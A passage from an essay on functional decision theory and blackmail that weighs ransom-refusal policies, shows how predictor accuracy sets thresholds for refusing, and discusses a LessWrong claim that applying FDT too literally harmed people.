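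In Argentina, the government's refusal to give in may have protected officials, but it seems to have redirected kidnappers more than it discouraged them. They turned to company executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas often kidnapped people for publicity, which they could get without a ransom. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins concludes that kidnappings fall mainly when the authorities catch the kidnappers or destroy their organisations. That fits the earlier point that refusal deters an adversary only if being refused leaves him worse off.

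The threshold rule for blackmail compares a refuser's risk of becoming a target with a payer's. If paying raises the risk of kidnapping by 87%, the highest estimate, the ratio of the two risks is 1/1.87, or about 53%. If paying raises it by 64%, the ratio is about 61%. So even if the research is right that concessions encourage kidnapping, refusal is the better policy only when the full cost of paying is more than half the harm that refusing does. In Mechanical Blackmail, the cost needs to exceed only 0.09% of that harm, because the error rate is 0.09%. A government may still have good reason to refuse, because the cost of a ransom includes whatever the terrorists do with the money. A family that cares only about its own members will seldom have good reason to refuse.

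### Using the rule as a human being

Even governments find it hard to keep to the policy. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, point out that the G8 countries pledged in 2013 not to pay ransoms to terrorists, and that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards. The United States released five Taliban prisoners in 2014 to recover a captured soldier. Across three studies with 1,547 participants, Mertes and colleagues found that telling people about the benefits of concessions made them more willing to support concessions. A government whose voters are thinking about a particular hostage is in much the same position as a blackmail victim who has already received the threat.

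An individual can't sign a treaty and usually has no other reliable way to bind herself. Omnizoid doubts that people can even choose which decision theory to believe. But deterrence doesn't always require perfect resolve. Someone who means to refuse but sometimes gives in is like the agent who refuses at random. She can still deter a blackmailer if he loses enough when refused and can't predict when she will give in.

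People are also hard to predict. A commenter on LessWrong says that in real life one might meet a predictor who is right 55% or 90% of the time, but never a perfect one. That accuracy is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but often not enough for it to recommend refusing blackmail. If a blackmailer predicts both payers and refusers with 90% accuracy, an FDT agent refuses only when the ransom is more than 11% of the threatened damage. At 55% accuracy, the ransom must be more than 82% of the damage. A person who follows FDT correctly will therefore pay many of the blackmailers she could meet, unless she has some other reason to refuse.

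She often will have one. As another commenter points out, paying shows a blackmailer that she will pay, which gives him good reason to come back and ask for more. That is a good argument for refusing under any decision theory, whatever one thinks about prediction. A reputation for refusing likewise gives blackmailers less reason to try. For human beings, "don't pay blackmailers" is a sound rule of thumb, but most of its support comes from considerations that CDT also recognises. Kokotajlo's suggested habits, such as refusing anything one recognises as exploitation, don't require much theory either.

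A post on LessWrong makes the much more serious allegation that taking FDT too literally has led several people to harm themselves or get themselves killed. The post imagines a version of Mechanical Blackmail in which refusing is fatal, and objects that an FDT agent would die to uphold a policy that can no longer benefit her. According to the post, people who come to see themselves as a single agent acting across many possible worlds can lose the sense that they are free to choose in the present. They feel bound by commitments they never examined, and may accept serious harm in this world for the sake of other worlds.

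Several readers asked for details and for evidence that FDT was responsible, rather than other serious problems in these people's lives, such as heavy drug use. The author was not certain that FDT was the only cause, but maintained that it had made the outcomes worse and that the same pattern had appeared independently in different people. The author would not name anyone publicly but offered to share documents privately. This is one person's interpretation of a few unidentified cases, with nothing to compare them with, so it cannot establish that the theory caused any harm.

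Other readers thought the reasoning described in the post misapplies FDT. The theory doesn't require other worlds to be real, since an agent can treat them as just a way of working out probabilities. It also doesn't tell people to give up their options in advance. One reader suspected a more general problem, that many kinds of emotionally powerful ideas can hurt people who are already unstable.

Suppose a woman values her life at $10,000,000 and someone threatens to kill her unless she pays $1,000. Under FDT, she should refuse only if he would mistakenly threaten fewer than one refuser in 10,000, and only if she is almost certain of this. No one can predict people that well, so she should pay, and on this point the arithmetic supports these readers. The proposal for a theory of commitment similarly advises that anyone who seemed to be in Bomb in real life should rethink all her assumptions.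 A person whose reasoning appears to require her own death has much better reason to doubt it, and to talk to someone she trusts, than to act on it.

The LessWrong post may still be right about the psychology. People can sincerely misapply a theory, and a rule to ignore the situation in front of them may be easier to misapply than most. The post's remedy is to care enough about oneself that planning to be sacrificed feels cruel. FDT is compatible with this, because an agent who values her own life more needs a more accurate predictor before she will risk it.
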